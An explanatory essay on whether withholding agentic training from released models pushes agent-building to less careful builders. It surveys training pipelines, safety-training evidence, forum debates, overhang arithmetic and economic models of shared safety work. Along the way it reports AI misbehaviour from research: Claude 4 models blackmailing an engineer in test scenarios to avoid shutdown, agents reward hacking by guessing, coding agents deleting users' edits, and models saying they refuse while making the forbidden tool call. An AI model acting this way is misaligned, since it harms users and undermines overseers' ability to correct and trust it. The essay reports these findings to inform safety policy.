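# Whether withholding agentic training from released models shifts agent-building to less careful actors

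## What does it mean to release a model without agentic training?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reacting to what happens. The language models at the core of current agents start out as text predictors. Developers make them competent at long tasks through agentic training. Most of this is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Withholding means releasing a capable model without this training. Some people who worry about dangerous agents favour withholding, while others expect it to backfire because whoever receives the model can try to add the training themselves.

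Agents and chatbots differ by degree, with no clear line between them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex ...". A model released without agentic training is therefore less agentic than it would otherwise be, but it may still be fairly agentic.

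### How developers make a model

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and acquires most of its general knowledge and ability in the process. The resulting base model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of example conversations, and it starts to behave like an assistant. RL follows, with a reward that can come from human preferences between answers (RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), the earlier stages fit the model to existing text, while RL optimizes it on its own outputs.

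RLHF and agentic RL use similar algorithms for different purposes. The essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* accepts RLHF, which mostly makes a model more helpful with what it already knows. It objects to "open-ended" RL that rewards a model for solving hard problems because, it argues, such rewards favour planning and strategy.

Real pipelines are messier than this sequence suggests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned another company's open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, into an agent in eight stages: supervised fine-tuning, then RL for reasoning, for coding and for following instructions, then three agent stages (general tool use, software work, web search), and finally RLHF. The first stage labelled as agent training is the fifth, but agent examples already made up about a third of the text the model learned from in stage one, and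 other AI models had written many of them. The later coding-agent stage, which the team cut short for lack of computing power, added only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test made of real bug reports from open-source projects, and the finished model did not keep that gain. *Controllable AI* describes supervised fine-tuning as bringing out and formatting abilities the model already has, while the Amazon team calls it a capability-building stage. Either way, agentic training includes demonstrations as well as RL, so a developer who skips only the RL has withheld less than it seems.

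### One bug, from the scaffold to the weights

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes when someone leaves the date field blank. A chat model can suggest a fix, but a person has to find the right file, paste the fix in, run the program and tell the model what happened. A scaffold is ordinary software that takes over that person's part by running the model in a loop with tools and memory, without changing the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls this software a harness.

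The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of available tools. The model writes a command, perhaps a search for the function that reads dates. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats as the model opens the file, runs the tests and reproduces the crash, edits two lines, runs the tests again and submits the fix.

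Anyone who can send text to a model can write such a loop, but the loop may work badly. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) put an open chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, into a scaffold with shell commands, an editor and search tools. It solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was that it kept writing commands in the wrong format.

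The team then trained it. They first ran the model ten times on each of several thousand practice bugs, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests and fine-tuned the model on those. That raised the score to 20.5%. RL came next, and a single step of it, applied to the blank-date bug, goes as follows. The current model makes ten separate attempts. Each attempt earns 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it fails, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. The algorithm then scores every attempt against the group:

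advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

If three of the ten attempts pass and none runs too long, the average is 0.3, so each success scores about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. The algorithm adjusts all of the model's parameters to make the text of the successful attempts slightly more likely and the text of the failed ones slightly less likely. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the algorithm drops it.

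This method is imprecise because it gives a pointless detour in a successful attempt the same credit as the edit that fixed the bug. Only repetition over many problems distinguishes the two. Still, after more than a hundred rounds, the model solved 39.0% of problems with the same tools it had at the start.

A score of 39% is low by late 2026. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3% for a model from NVIDIA. OpenAI has also stopped reporting results on the benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The gap between 11% and 39% is more useful than the score itself because it measures what training added to one model that already had a scaffold.

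That reward doesn't depend on how the model got the tests to pass, or on whether anyone should want the task done. Golubev and colleagues note that it pushes the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely. Models also find shortcuts that earn the reward but defeat its purpose, which is known as reward hacking. For example, the Amazon team gave its search agent a small bonus for presenting a final answer in the right format. The agent learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching, and the team had to remove the bonus.

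### Safety training for agents, and why chat refusals fall short

Safety-oriented agent training is meant to make an agent refuse harmful tasks, respect limits, resist hijacking and not cheat. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes such training for a coding agent. To teach refusal, OpenAI generated artificial requests, code snippets and computer environments involving malware, including borderline cases where the model should help only with defence. To prevent hijacking, it trained the model to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in a web page or file that the agent will read. OpenAI also found that its coding models tended to destroy data when they encountered edits the user had made while they were working. So during RL it added a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI's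 *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the same training for a later model.

Both system cards also list protections that are part of the product rather than the model: a sandbox that confines the agent to one folder, and network access that stays off unless the user turns it on. Someone who builds a different scaffold around the same model has to add these protections themselves.

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when given tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came once as plain chat and again with tools available, such as one for wiring money or changing a student's grade. Depending on the model, 44–76% of the harmful requests were refused in chat, but 10–52% of those refused requests led to an unsafe tool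 call when tools were available. The 10% figure makes its model look safer than it was, because that model rarely used tools at all and made an unsafe call every time it used them on a harmful request. The versions with tools also named the tools in the request, so some of the difference may come from the wording rather than from access to tools. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions narrowed the gap between chat and tool use in all five models but did not eliminate it in any of them.

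In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that six leading models of the time sometimes said they could not help while making the forbidden tool call in the same interaction. There were 219 such cases even under instructions that stressed safety.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that their safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Such training had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it was not enough for agents. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models with access to tools sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

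In the same work, however, Anthropic greatly improved agent behaviour with a small set of chat-only transcripts in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Adding tool descriptions to its chat exercises improved behaviour further, even though the tools were of no use for the request. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that training on plain-text refusals cut harmful tool use by 20 to 62 percentage points in three open models, but the same recipe gave no clear result in others. Chat training can therefore improve agent behaviour, but a developer has to test whether it did.

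### Forms of withholding

A developer can withhold at several points, and they leave quite different things in other people's hands.

The most thorough option is to release only the base model. Recipients then have to do all the post-training themselves, including teaching the model to hold a conversation. But a model released as a "base model" can already include some agentic training if the developer publishes it after "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and post-training. Singhal and colleagues report that pretraining data contain almost no records of agents at work, but that leading developers now include such records in midtraining. In NVIDIA's version, they make up a tenth of the mix. In an early experiment, a model midtrained with these records scored 3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one midtrained without them, after identical fine-tuning.

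A developer can also release a chat model trained on short tasks. Such a model follows instructions, answers questions and writes a function on request, but has had no practice at work with dozens of dependent steps. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* recommends something close to this. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score of 11.4% gives a rough idea of how such a model performs in a scaffold. The narrowest form of withholding removes one dangerous skill, for example by leaving cyberattack exercises out of an otherwise complete agentic training, so the public gets a working agent that lacks that skill.

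All of these differ from designing a system that is meant never to become an agent, as the nonprofit LawZero intends with its Scientist AI.

### Forms of release

The effect of withholding agentic training also depends on how people can access the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and retrain them in any way they can afford. They can add agentic training or remove safety training. The developer cannot see any of this or take the model back.

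A fine-tuning service keeps the parameters on the developer's computers. Customers upload examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model for them. The developer chooses which training methods to offer, can screen the data, and can close an account.

Customers who can access only a model's outputs can't change the model, but they can build a scaffold around it. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that an outside company assembles from OpenAI's model, some instructions and an email template. Customers can also save the outputs and train a different model on them, which is called distillation. The developer's terms of use may forbid this, though the developer may not notice when it happens. The outputs of a model without agentic training are a poor source of agent demonstrations, so withholding that training restricts these customers more than it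 restricts people who have open weights.

### Who the third parties are

A third party is anyone, other than the original developer, who turns a released model into an agent. Shavit and colleagues point out that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model shares the responsibilities of a model developer. Withholding agentic training makes more companies fine-tune models and so share those responsibilities.

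Rival labs train their own models from scratch, so they have the least need for anyone else's. They matter mainly because they may sell the finished agent that the careful developer declined to offer. Funded product companies lack their own frontier model but have money, engineers and customers. Cursor, which sells a code editor, took the open-weight Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining it on code and then trained it with large-scale RL inside a copy of Cursor's own product. Amazon's team also belongs in this group, at least for the Rufus-Air project, whose supervised stage ran on 512 high-end chips.

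Hobbyists and small research groups cannot pay for that. They write scaffolds, fine-tune smaller models on public data and share the results, which others may then put to serious use. Malicious users want an agent for fraud, intrusion or worse, and see safety training as an obstacle. Some are individuals with no more resources than a hobbyist, while others are backed by a state. Many will not train anything if they can use an agent somebody else has built.

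The dispute is about what others will do with a model that a careful developer releases without agentic training. One side holds that they will add it themselves, with worse safety training or none, so the careful developer will only have handed the job to them. The other side holds that adding agentic training is hard enough that they will build fewer dangerous agents, or build them later.

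## Why might withholding hand agent-building to others, and what is the reply?

The dispute began before anyone had a useful agent. On 25 January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, posted notes on the forum LessWrong about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. The usual example is running a company, and Krueger thought nobody should try to build an "AI CEO". He wanted researchers to make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel able to judge, and he hoped for broad agreement against anything more ambitious.

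Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied that the danger depends much more on how capable a system is than on whether people try to employ it as a chief executive. He thought that if developers kept building larger language models but never trained them to act, anyone who fine-tuned one could still cause a catastrophe, and even a small quirk of behaviour might lead a model to take over.

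Withholding agentic training may hand agent-building to others because the developer has already done pretraining, which is by far the largest and most expensive stage. If the remaining training is cheap, safety depends on every holder of the model deciding not to do it.

Christiano wanted people to stop creating models smart enough to take over. He did not conclude that careful developers should train and release agents themselves. He said he would not push back if researchers agreed to train language models but keep them off complicated work. But he objected to making that the safety community's main request, because he thought it was less reasonable than asking people to stop building ever larger models.

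Krueger saw no conflict between the two requests. He thought the success of both depended on whether humanity was worried and coordinated enough to develop AI responsibly. He also wrote that without RL or some other training method that seems designed to produce agency, developers probably wouldn't get agents for a long time, if ever.

Ediz Ucar challenged that claim in a later exchange under the same post. He described a perfect oracle, which only answers questions and has no goals, inside a scaffold that keeps asking it for the best next action towards a goal and carries out each answer. The result, he argued, is an agent, although nobody has trained the oracle to be one. Krueger answered that he had meant to count such scaffolding among the schemes that produce agency. Ucar replied that it made no difference, since someone would build the agents even if Krueger did not. Krueger agreed,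 saying that the developer who holds back doesn't get agents for a long time, but "someone else does though".

That is a large concession, but it doesn't undermine his whole position. His original post warned against the excuse that "if we don't, someone else will". He argued that the excuse is sound only up to a tipping point, after which one person's choice strongly affects what everybody regards as normal, and that this point differs between kinds of research and application. One developer's abstention changes little when every rival is already selling agents, but if most have held back so far, the first to stop holding back may change a great deal.

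The premise that others will do the work anyway can also support withholding. Another commenter under Krueger's post used it to argue that safety researchers should leave superhuman training methods alone, because companies have every commercial reason to develop them without help. The same could be said of agentic training. If third parties will add it regardless, a careful developer who adds it first may only save them some work. The case against withholding therefore also needs the claim that the careful version would be safer and that people would use it instead of the others.

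Later events partly supported both men. People were already trying Ucar's recipe in 2023, most visibly with Auto-GPT, an open-source scaffold in which a language model set itself sub-tasks and worked through them. It mostly failed, because small errors compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, compared with 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. A proponent of scaffolding later admitted that he had kept expecting companies or hobbyists to produce useful agents, and that neither had. Krueger was therefore right that a loop around a text predictor did not make much of an agent, at least with the models of the day. But someone soon did the training. By September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a model it had trained with RL to solve hard problems, and training for tool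 use followed.

### The overhang argument

In July 2023 Christiano made a different argument, which people now often apply to withholding, although he was defending only the publication of test results. ARC Evals, a team at his organisation, tested language-model agents for dangerous abilities, and some people in the safety community thought that publishing the results would help others build better agents. Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing information about what models can and cannot do were five to ten times the harm from any acceleration, mostly because developers and governments take too few precautions when they underestimate AI. He also gave a reason to worry less about the acceleration itself.

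The reason was overhang, the gap between what a model does now and what it could do with cheap further work. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, and that work mattered, a small extra investment could produce a sudden jump in overall performance. Christiano called the neglected work "dry tinder". As the incentives grew, companies would rush to invest and make all the easy improvements at once, probably when the underlying models were more dangerous. Making those improvements earlier would leave fewer for that period, so progress would be slower then.

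He put rough numbers on this. Suppose better agents bring AI progress forward by one day now, so that society loses a day of preparation. Christiano guessed that about half a day would come back later through slower progress, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now, and in many cases much more. He expected far more technical work on risk once systems became risky, and thought researchers would then be studying models closer to the ones that matter. Governments, too, respond mainly to what AI can already do. The net value, measured in present days, is

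net = (days returned later × value of a later day) − 1

His central guess gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration neither helps nor harms. He expected the value of a day of policy work to double several more times, so the table also shows the result if a later day is worth four present days.

| Days returned later, per day lost now | Net, if a later day is worth 2 | Net, if a later day is worth 4 |
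|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The signs reverse for a developer who slows agents down by withholding. If a later day is worth two days now, withholding a day's progress gains a full day when none of the delay is lost later, breaks even when half is lost, and loses 0.8 of a day when 90% is lost. Christiano found the whole range defensible, so his numbers don't establish whether the effect is good or bad. He called the sign ambiguous and himself ambivalent. He tentatively guessed that improving agents did some good, but he would strongly discourage anyone from speeding them up to improve safety.

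The half-day figure also depends on conditions in 2023. Christiano noted that the average offset across all kinds of progress has to be zero, because speeding up everything by one day brings the future one day closer. A speedup now is partly offset later only if the field is underfunded and can expand easily, as he believed agent-building was in 2023. Funding has since grown. Amazon and Cursor have both paid for large-scale agent training on top of other companies' models, and leading developers now begin such training as early as midtraining. By Christiano's reasoning, the offset should have shrunk as funding increased, which weakens the argument against withholding.

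Publishing a finding about agents gives the whole field an easy improvement at once, leaving one fewer to make later. When a developer instead trains its own model in private, other developers may still have that improvement ahead of them. They learn that it can be done and that customers want it, and they may train their own models on the agent's outputs, but this effect is weaker than the one Christiano was estimating.

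A comment under his post raised the same issue using the example of ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT whose creator had instructed it to destroy humanity. If people are going to build such a thing within weeks anyway, testing a copy in a controlled setting first is clearly useful. But building a better version than anyone would otherwise have tried, or building it much sooner, is probably a bad idea. The commenter also warned about major laboratories each building a dangerous system because they expect the others to, which helps make that expectation come true.

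One version of the overhang worry is about planning. In the older picture of AI risk, the first goal-seeking agents would be weak, giving people time to learn from them while they had only about as much influence as an unimportant person. Language models may remove that period because they have become good at planning and forecasting without pursuing goals of their own. The first real agent could use them to get excellent plans and forecasts as soon as it had a goal.

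The argument can make even useful safety work look harmful. Suppose a technique for understanding models improves their planning from somewhat below human level to somewhat above it. People can already plan at human level, so they gain only from the part of the improvement above that level, while an agent that could not plan at all gains from all of it. On this argument, developers should speed up agents and slow down the language models that plan for them.

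This variant assumes that the agent and its adviser are separate systems. In practice, developers have mostly built agents from language models, so the overhang is knowledge from pretraining that a single model cannot yet use over a long task. Only half of the recommendation is about agents, and a developer who cites it as a reason to release trained agents while continuing to build larger models is ignoring the other half.

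### Readable steps or end-to-end training

Christiano's second reason for being relaxed about agents was that he considered language-model agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In the design he had in mind, software breaks a task into parts that a person would understand, a language model does each part, and the parts communicate in plain language. At each step the model chooses something a person would rate highly, so it avoids sub-plans that people would find unacceptable. Nobody has to specify a measurable goal, which removes the usual cause of reward hacking. Good scaffolding also lets a smaller model reach a given level of ability, so less of the thinking happens inside a network that nobody can read.

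Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the field would develop this way. He argued that breaking tasks into readable parts hardly improved performance on anything, and that Auto-GPT did not work. He expected developers to train agents end to end, by putting a model into complicated environments and rewarding it for the final result. He thought the resulting systems would not be easy to audit or align, and that this was among the worst ways AI could develop. Christiano offered to bet on it. He guessed that end-to-end training would improve agents' performance at most marginally, and probably less than RLHF had.

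Habryka was right on that point. In Golubev and colleagues' experiment, end-to-end RL nearly doubled the score reached with fine-tuning alone. Cursor's Composer 2 is a commercial example of the same approach.

Christiano was more accurate about how agents would look from outside. He predicted that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after written reasoning and tool use would keep growing, and that even models trained end to end would take steps that look comprehensible and use tools made for humans. A coding agent today still searches files, runs tests and edits lines, and a programmer can follow the log. But his safety argument also required that a person would approve of each step, and when the reward is for passing tests, nobody rates the individual steps. He also thought that agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, but Amazon's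 search agent learned to collect a bonus by guessing while it was still far less useful than a person.

In the same discussion, Christiano distinguished between rewarding process and rewarding outcomes. In what he called process-based RL, an overseer judges a proposed action on its merits, perhaps after reading a justification or hearing other AI systems debate it, and the reward does not depend on what happens when the model carries the action out. He thought this carried about the same risk as training a model to imitate people. Rewarding an agent for a passing test suite is outcome-based, so his reassurance doesn't apply to it. This doesn't undermine his reasoning about overhang, since he said he would have been ambivalent even if agents had no safety advantage, but it does remove the presumption that more work on agents means safer AI at a given level of ability.

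### The case for restraint

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* appeared in December 2024, just after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. Its argument starts from what each kind of training rewards. Training a model to predict human text puts only weak pressure on it to exceed the ability of the people who wrote the text. It also gives the model no incentive for strategic deception, because it doesn't reward planning beyond the next stretch of text. RL on hard problems removes both limits, because it rewards planning ahead and continued improvement past human level.

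The essay also argues that people could lose the ability to check a model's reasoning. A model that reasons in writing before it answers leaves a readable record. Once training rewards only the final answer, the model may write whatever text helps it get there, including text that looks like ordinary logic but carries extra information for the model's own use. The essay therefore treats scaffolds around plain language models as a minor concern, and the same scaffolds around models trained with open-ended RL as a larger one. Like Christiano, it favors readable steps, and it concludes that developers should leave out the training that most improves agents.

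One commenter made Ucar's argument more forcefully, agreeing that not making agents would be far safer but putting the chance that humanity would stop at pure language models at approximately zero. The commenter argued that people want systems to do their work rather than tell them how to do it. Given a smart enough model, a prompt telling it to keep pursuing a goal with certain tools would be enough to make an agent, and if legislators banned this, people would do it illegally or from another country. The essay's author largely agreed about the difficulty, but argued for establishing which path is safer before deciding what to ask for. That order is fair, but it means the essay supports a world without open-ended RL, which is different from one developer going without it.

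Another commenter then said that if AI is going to reach a certain level of capability, it is better to get there through a weaker text generator with RL and written reasoning than through a stronger generator that does everything internally. The author objected to this premise, because the first priority is to avoid reaching a dangerous level at all, and a comparison at fixed capability assumes that AI will reach it. Christiano's argument for agents had also held capability fixed.

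Which comparison is right depends on what others do. If they will bring AI to the same level whatever a careful developer decides, the choice is between different routes to that level, and the commenter has a point. If restraint lowers the level that anyone reaches, or delays reaching it, the author has a point. The commenter also conceded that adding RL to any particular text generator makes it riskier. A developer who withholds it from a finished model therefore does make the released model less dangerous, and the objection to withholding has to rest entirely on what other people do next.

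A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post thought governments could agree to stop advanced RL. He pointed out that very few countries have nuclear weapons, although one might have expected every state to want them, and that politicians regularly give up economic growth for other ends. A critic answered that the nuclear comparison understates the temptation to defect. A small country that developed advanced AI alone might become the world's leading economic power within ten years, so a single defector could undo the agreement.

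Christiano was more hopeful than the critic about coordination but doubted that "no RL" was the right rule. Developers can get much the same effect by other means, such as fine-tuning a model on its own best attempts, as Golubev and colleagues did before they began RL. Regulators would have to monitor nearly every use of AI to prevent all such methods, but only the largest training runs to enforce a limit on model size. Christiano also favored limiting model size in January 2023. His position is awkward for both sides of the present dispute because it implies that a developer who has already trained and released a very capable model has left restraint too late.

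A more basic doubt is that a very capable model may not be able to remain a mere predictor. One researcher was once reassured by the idea that it could, but came to think that a system must in some sense keep pursuing a goal through failed attempts to do original research, so any training that produces the ability to do research also produces some goal-directedness. If he is right, the amount of RL is a poor guide to danger once a model is capable enough. Withholding agentic training would then protect less than it appears to, though this wouldn't make adding RL any safer.

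### Many specialised builders

Both sides so far treat the spread of agent-building to third parties as a drawback, but *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)* welcomes something like it. The essay imagines AI companies that start with a language model and use RL to train it for one well-defined job at a time, with people preparing the data and tests for each job. It compares this to comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as many bounded services with no single general agent in charge.

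The essay predicts that such companies will win for commercial reasons. Training on enough examples of a task reliably improves performance on it, whereas gains in mathematics have carried over to other fields only to a limited extent. A narrow model should also be cheaper to run. And competitors cannot easily copy a firm's private dataset for its niche, while the few clever tricks behind a general system could leak. The safety argument is that many limited models, each trained for its own problem, pose less risk than one model that can do everything. If third parties use a model released without agentic training in this way, shifting agent-building to them might be harmless or even an improvement.

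Critics in the comments first disputed the economics. They argued that language models do not seem to get worse at one task when they learn another, so a company with a general model can buy data for every niche and train one system on all of it. A specialist that retrains an open-weight model for a single job would then have a product no better at that job and worse at the rest. The essay's author conceded that large AI companies would probably dominate programming, but made an exception for work that depends on tacit knowledge or repeated adjustment on site, such as factory robots, a firm's own paperwork and laboratory research. Self-driving cars took more than a decade of that kind of adjustment.

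Specialised models have their own difficulties. One commenter imagined a plumbing robot and an electrician robot in a house where the tap gives electric shocks. Neither can fix it because the fault falls between their jobs, so customers will want a robot that can do both. If enough jobs are combined this way, the result is a general agent again. Somebody will also want to automate AI research. A model specialised in that work could be asked to build the general system that specialisation was meant to avoid, and training such a model would probably mean letting it run arbitrary code. The essay acknowledges that specialised models might combine into something general, and that people might misuse them in the meantime.

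Its claim about scope is stronger than its claim that present-day models with defined tasks are roughly aligned with their users and creators. Amazon's search agent had a defined task and still learned to guess. A narrow task limits the damage such habits can do but doesn't prevent them. A specialist's agent may also be less narrow than its task, because it starts from a general language model and keeps much of that model's knowledge. Whether many small builders are safer than one large developer therefore depends partly on how general a model the small builders start from, which the original developer controls.

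## Under what conditions would withholding do more harm than good?

Withholding removes the harm that a careful developer's agent would have done and adds harm from the agents people use instead. Which is larger depends mainly on how many people switch and how much more harmful the other agents are. The following arithmetic illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers and does not come from a published model.

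### The break-even condition

Take all the agent use that would occur if the careful developer released its agent, and count it as 1. Let h_c be the harm per unit of use from the careful developer's agent, and h_t the harm per unit from third parties' agents. Some third parties would retrain the careful agent even if they could have it as it is, for example to remove its refusals. Let m be their share of the use. The harm under release is then

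m × h_t + (1 − m) × h_c

Under withholding, nobody uses the careful agent. A share d of the use reappears through agents that others build or supply, which is displacement, and the rest never happens. The harm is

d × h_t

Withholding does less harm when the second amount is smaller than the first. Dividing both by h_t gives

d < m + (1 − m) × (h_c / h_t)

The right-hand side is the highest displacement at which withholding still breaks even. With m = 0.1, it falls quickly as the other agents get worse:

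| Harm of others' agents, relative to the careful one | Break-even displacement |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 |
| 1.5 times | 0.70 |
| 2 times | 0.55 |
| 4 times | 0.325 |
| 10 times | 0.19 |

If everyone's agents are equally harmful, withholding increases harm only if it leads to more agent use than release would. If other builders' agents are four times as harmful, withholding does more harm than good once about a third of the use it displaces moves to those agents.

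Assume that the retrainers end up with third-party agents whether or not agentic training is withheld. Withholding then does less harm than releasing as long as the fraction of people who would have used the careful agent but switch to a third-party one is below h_c / h_t. If third-party agents are four times as harmful as the careful agent, that means fewer than one user in four.

Two people can agree on how much use would move to other agents and still disagree about withholding, because they may differ on how harmful those agents would be. If half the use reappears elsewhere, withholding does more harm than good once the other agents are more than 2.25 times as harmful as the careful developer's.

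Third parties also need time to build their agents. Suppose those agents arrive T months late, and the comparison covers a window of L months, perhaps until a stronger model replaces this one or better defences exist. If use is steady throughout the window, the delay reduces d to d × (1 − T/L). With d = 0.5 and a delay of 6 months, a 12-month window gives 0.25, which is below the 0.325 threshold, so withholding does less harm. If the agents and their builders stay the same but the window is 24 months, the result is 0.375, and withholding does more harm.

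Steady use is a generous assumption, since people usually adopt a new product gradually. If use grows linearly from zero, only a quarter of the year's use falls in the first six months of a 12-month window. The same 6-month delay leaves an effective displacement of 0.375, which reverses the conclusion even in the short window.

### What the sum leaves out

The largest omission is the good that agents do. Suppose the careful agent does more good than harm and the others do more harm than good. Withholding then loses the careful agent's net benefit and adds net harm if anyone switches to the others. It can be better than release only if release would have led to more use of the harmful agents. So an advocate of withholding usually has to believe that even the careful agent does more harm than good.

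That is easier to believe when the harm includes rare catastrophes. Average harm per task is a suitable measure for frequent accidents such as deleted files, but an agent could complete a million tasks without incident and still carry a small chance of a disaster that outweighs everything else. Suppose ordinary harm per unit of use is 1 for the careful agent and 4 for the others, and the same catastrophic risk adds 10 to each. The totals are 11 and 14, so the others are only about 1.3 times as harmful, and the threshold rises from 0.325 to 0.81. If the careful developer's training mainly prevents catastrophes, the threshold falls instead.

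Third-party agents may also be weaker, and an agent that fails at most long tasks will fail at most harmful ones too. If carelessness in building an agent makes it four times as harmful when it works, but it works only a third as often, it is about 1.3 times as harmful overall. This calculation assumes failures do no harm, but an unreliable agent with access to someone's files can do a lot of damage by failing.

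Finally, a released agent can give misusers a head start. The sum uses the same h_t for an agent that a third party builds alone and for a careful agent stripped of its safety training, but the stripped agent will often be more capable. If it is eight times as harmful as the original, while independently built agents remain four times as harmful, the threshold rises from 0.325 to 0.425. This matters most with open weights, since a developer that hosts its agent can restrict retraining. In a related result, *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic analysis of model releases, finds that public release gives the newest model to both attackers and defenders, while early access for defenders alone keeps attackers one generation behind.

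A single figure for the delay hides who is waiting. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses the withholding of a model's weights, and the reasoning carries over to withheld training. Withholding delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability. Commey gives each group a yearly rate, λ, at which its members find a substitute. After t years, the extra capability that release would have given a group is

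q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who may steal or copy a model, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, release has added 0.39q for the adversaries and 0.50q for the defenders, so withholding costs the defenders more. But an opportunistic criminal with almost no chance of finding a substitute gains nearly the whole of q from release.

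In a simple version of the model, release becomes better than controlled access once sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than a certain rate. There is no such threshold if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, or the harm from being unable to recall a release is great enough, because controlled access is then better however fast they find substitutes. If the benefits of release are large enough, release is always better. Commey also compared four release policies, ranging from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions and rose to 32.3% when he widened it, so it reflects the choice of assumptions and is not the probability that controlled access is right.

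### When two developers share the safety work

The break-even calculation treats the harmfulness of third parties' agents as fixed, but that harmfulness depends on how much safety work those parties choose to do. Their choice may depend on how much the original developer has already done. Economists have begun to model this.

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a game between a generalist, who builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, who adapts it. They first agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then chooses how far to improve the model, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further. In the paper's illustration, the generalist brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. The product earns 25, which they split 20 to 5, and each pays for its own work.

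The paper finds that every potential specialist either contributes, free-rides by selling the model unchanged, or abstains. The choice depends largely on whether the product would be profitable without further work, and whether a little more work would bring in more than it costs. If a model were released without agentic training, a contributor would train an agent, a free-rider would sell the model in a basic scaffold, and an abstainer would build nothing. Displacement through capable agents comes mainly from contributors.

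That game is about performance. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, apply it to safety. In the simplest version, the generalist brings safety to β₀ and the specialist raises it to β₁. Their profits are

generalist: δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the generalist's share of revenue, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. This cost rises with the square of effort, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

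Suppose all the constants equal 1, as in the paper's example, and the generalist and specialist each get half the revenue. Without regulation, the generalist raises safety only to 0.25, because beyond that, extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach 0.49, the generalist does no safety work because it knows the specialist must meet the floor anyway. The specialist raises safety from 0 to 0.49 by itself and earns only 0.0049, barely enough to stay in business, while the generalist's profit rises to 0.245. The product is slightly less safe than it would be without the rule. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, so a lower floor can reduce safety by almost a quarter.

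Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form in which both parties get part of the revenue has some floor that backfires, but that a floor at or above the unregulated level of safety cannot. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company building an application for clinical notes. Under a rule that covers only that company, it does more safety work, while the developer of the underlying model may do less. Yildirim (2026) reported the work in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* when a journal published it in July 2026, but that headline is broader than the theorem, which concerns weak rules on the specialist alone.

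Rules on both parties can help everyone. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each party's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rules, both do too little safety work because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue from it. They would like to promise each other more, but without rules to bind them, the specialist, which moves last, would break its promise.

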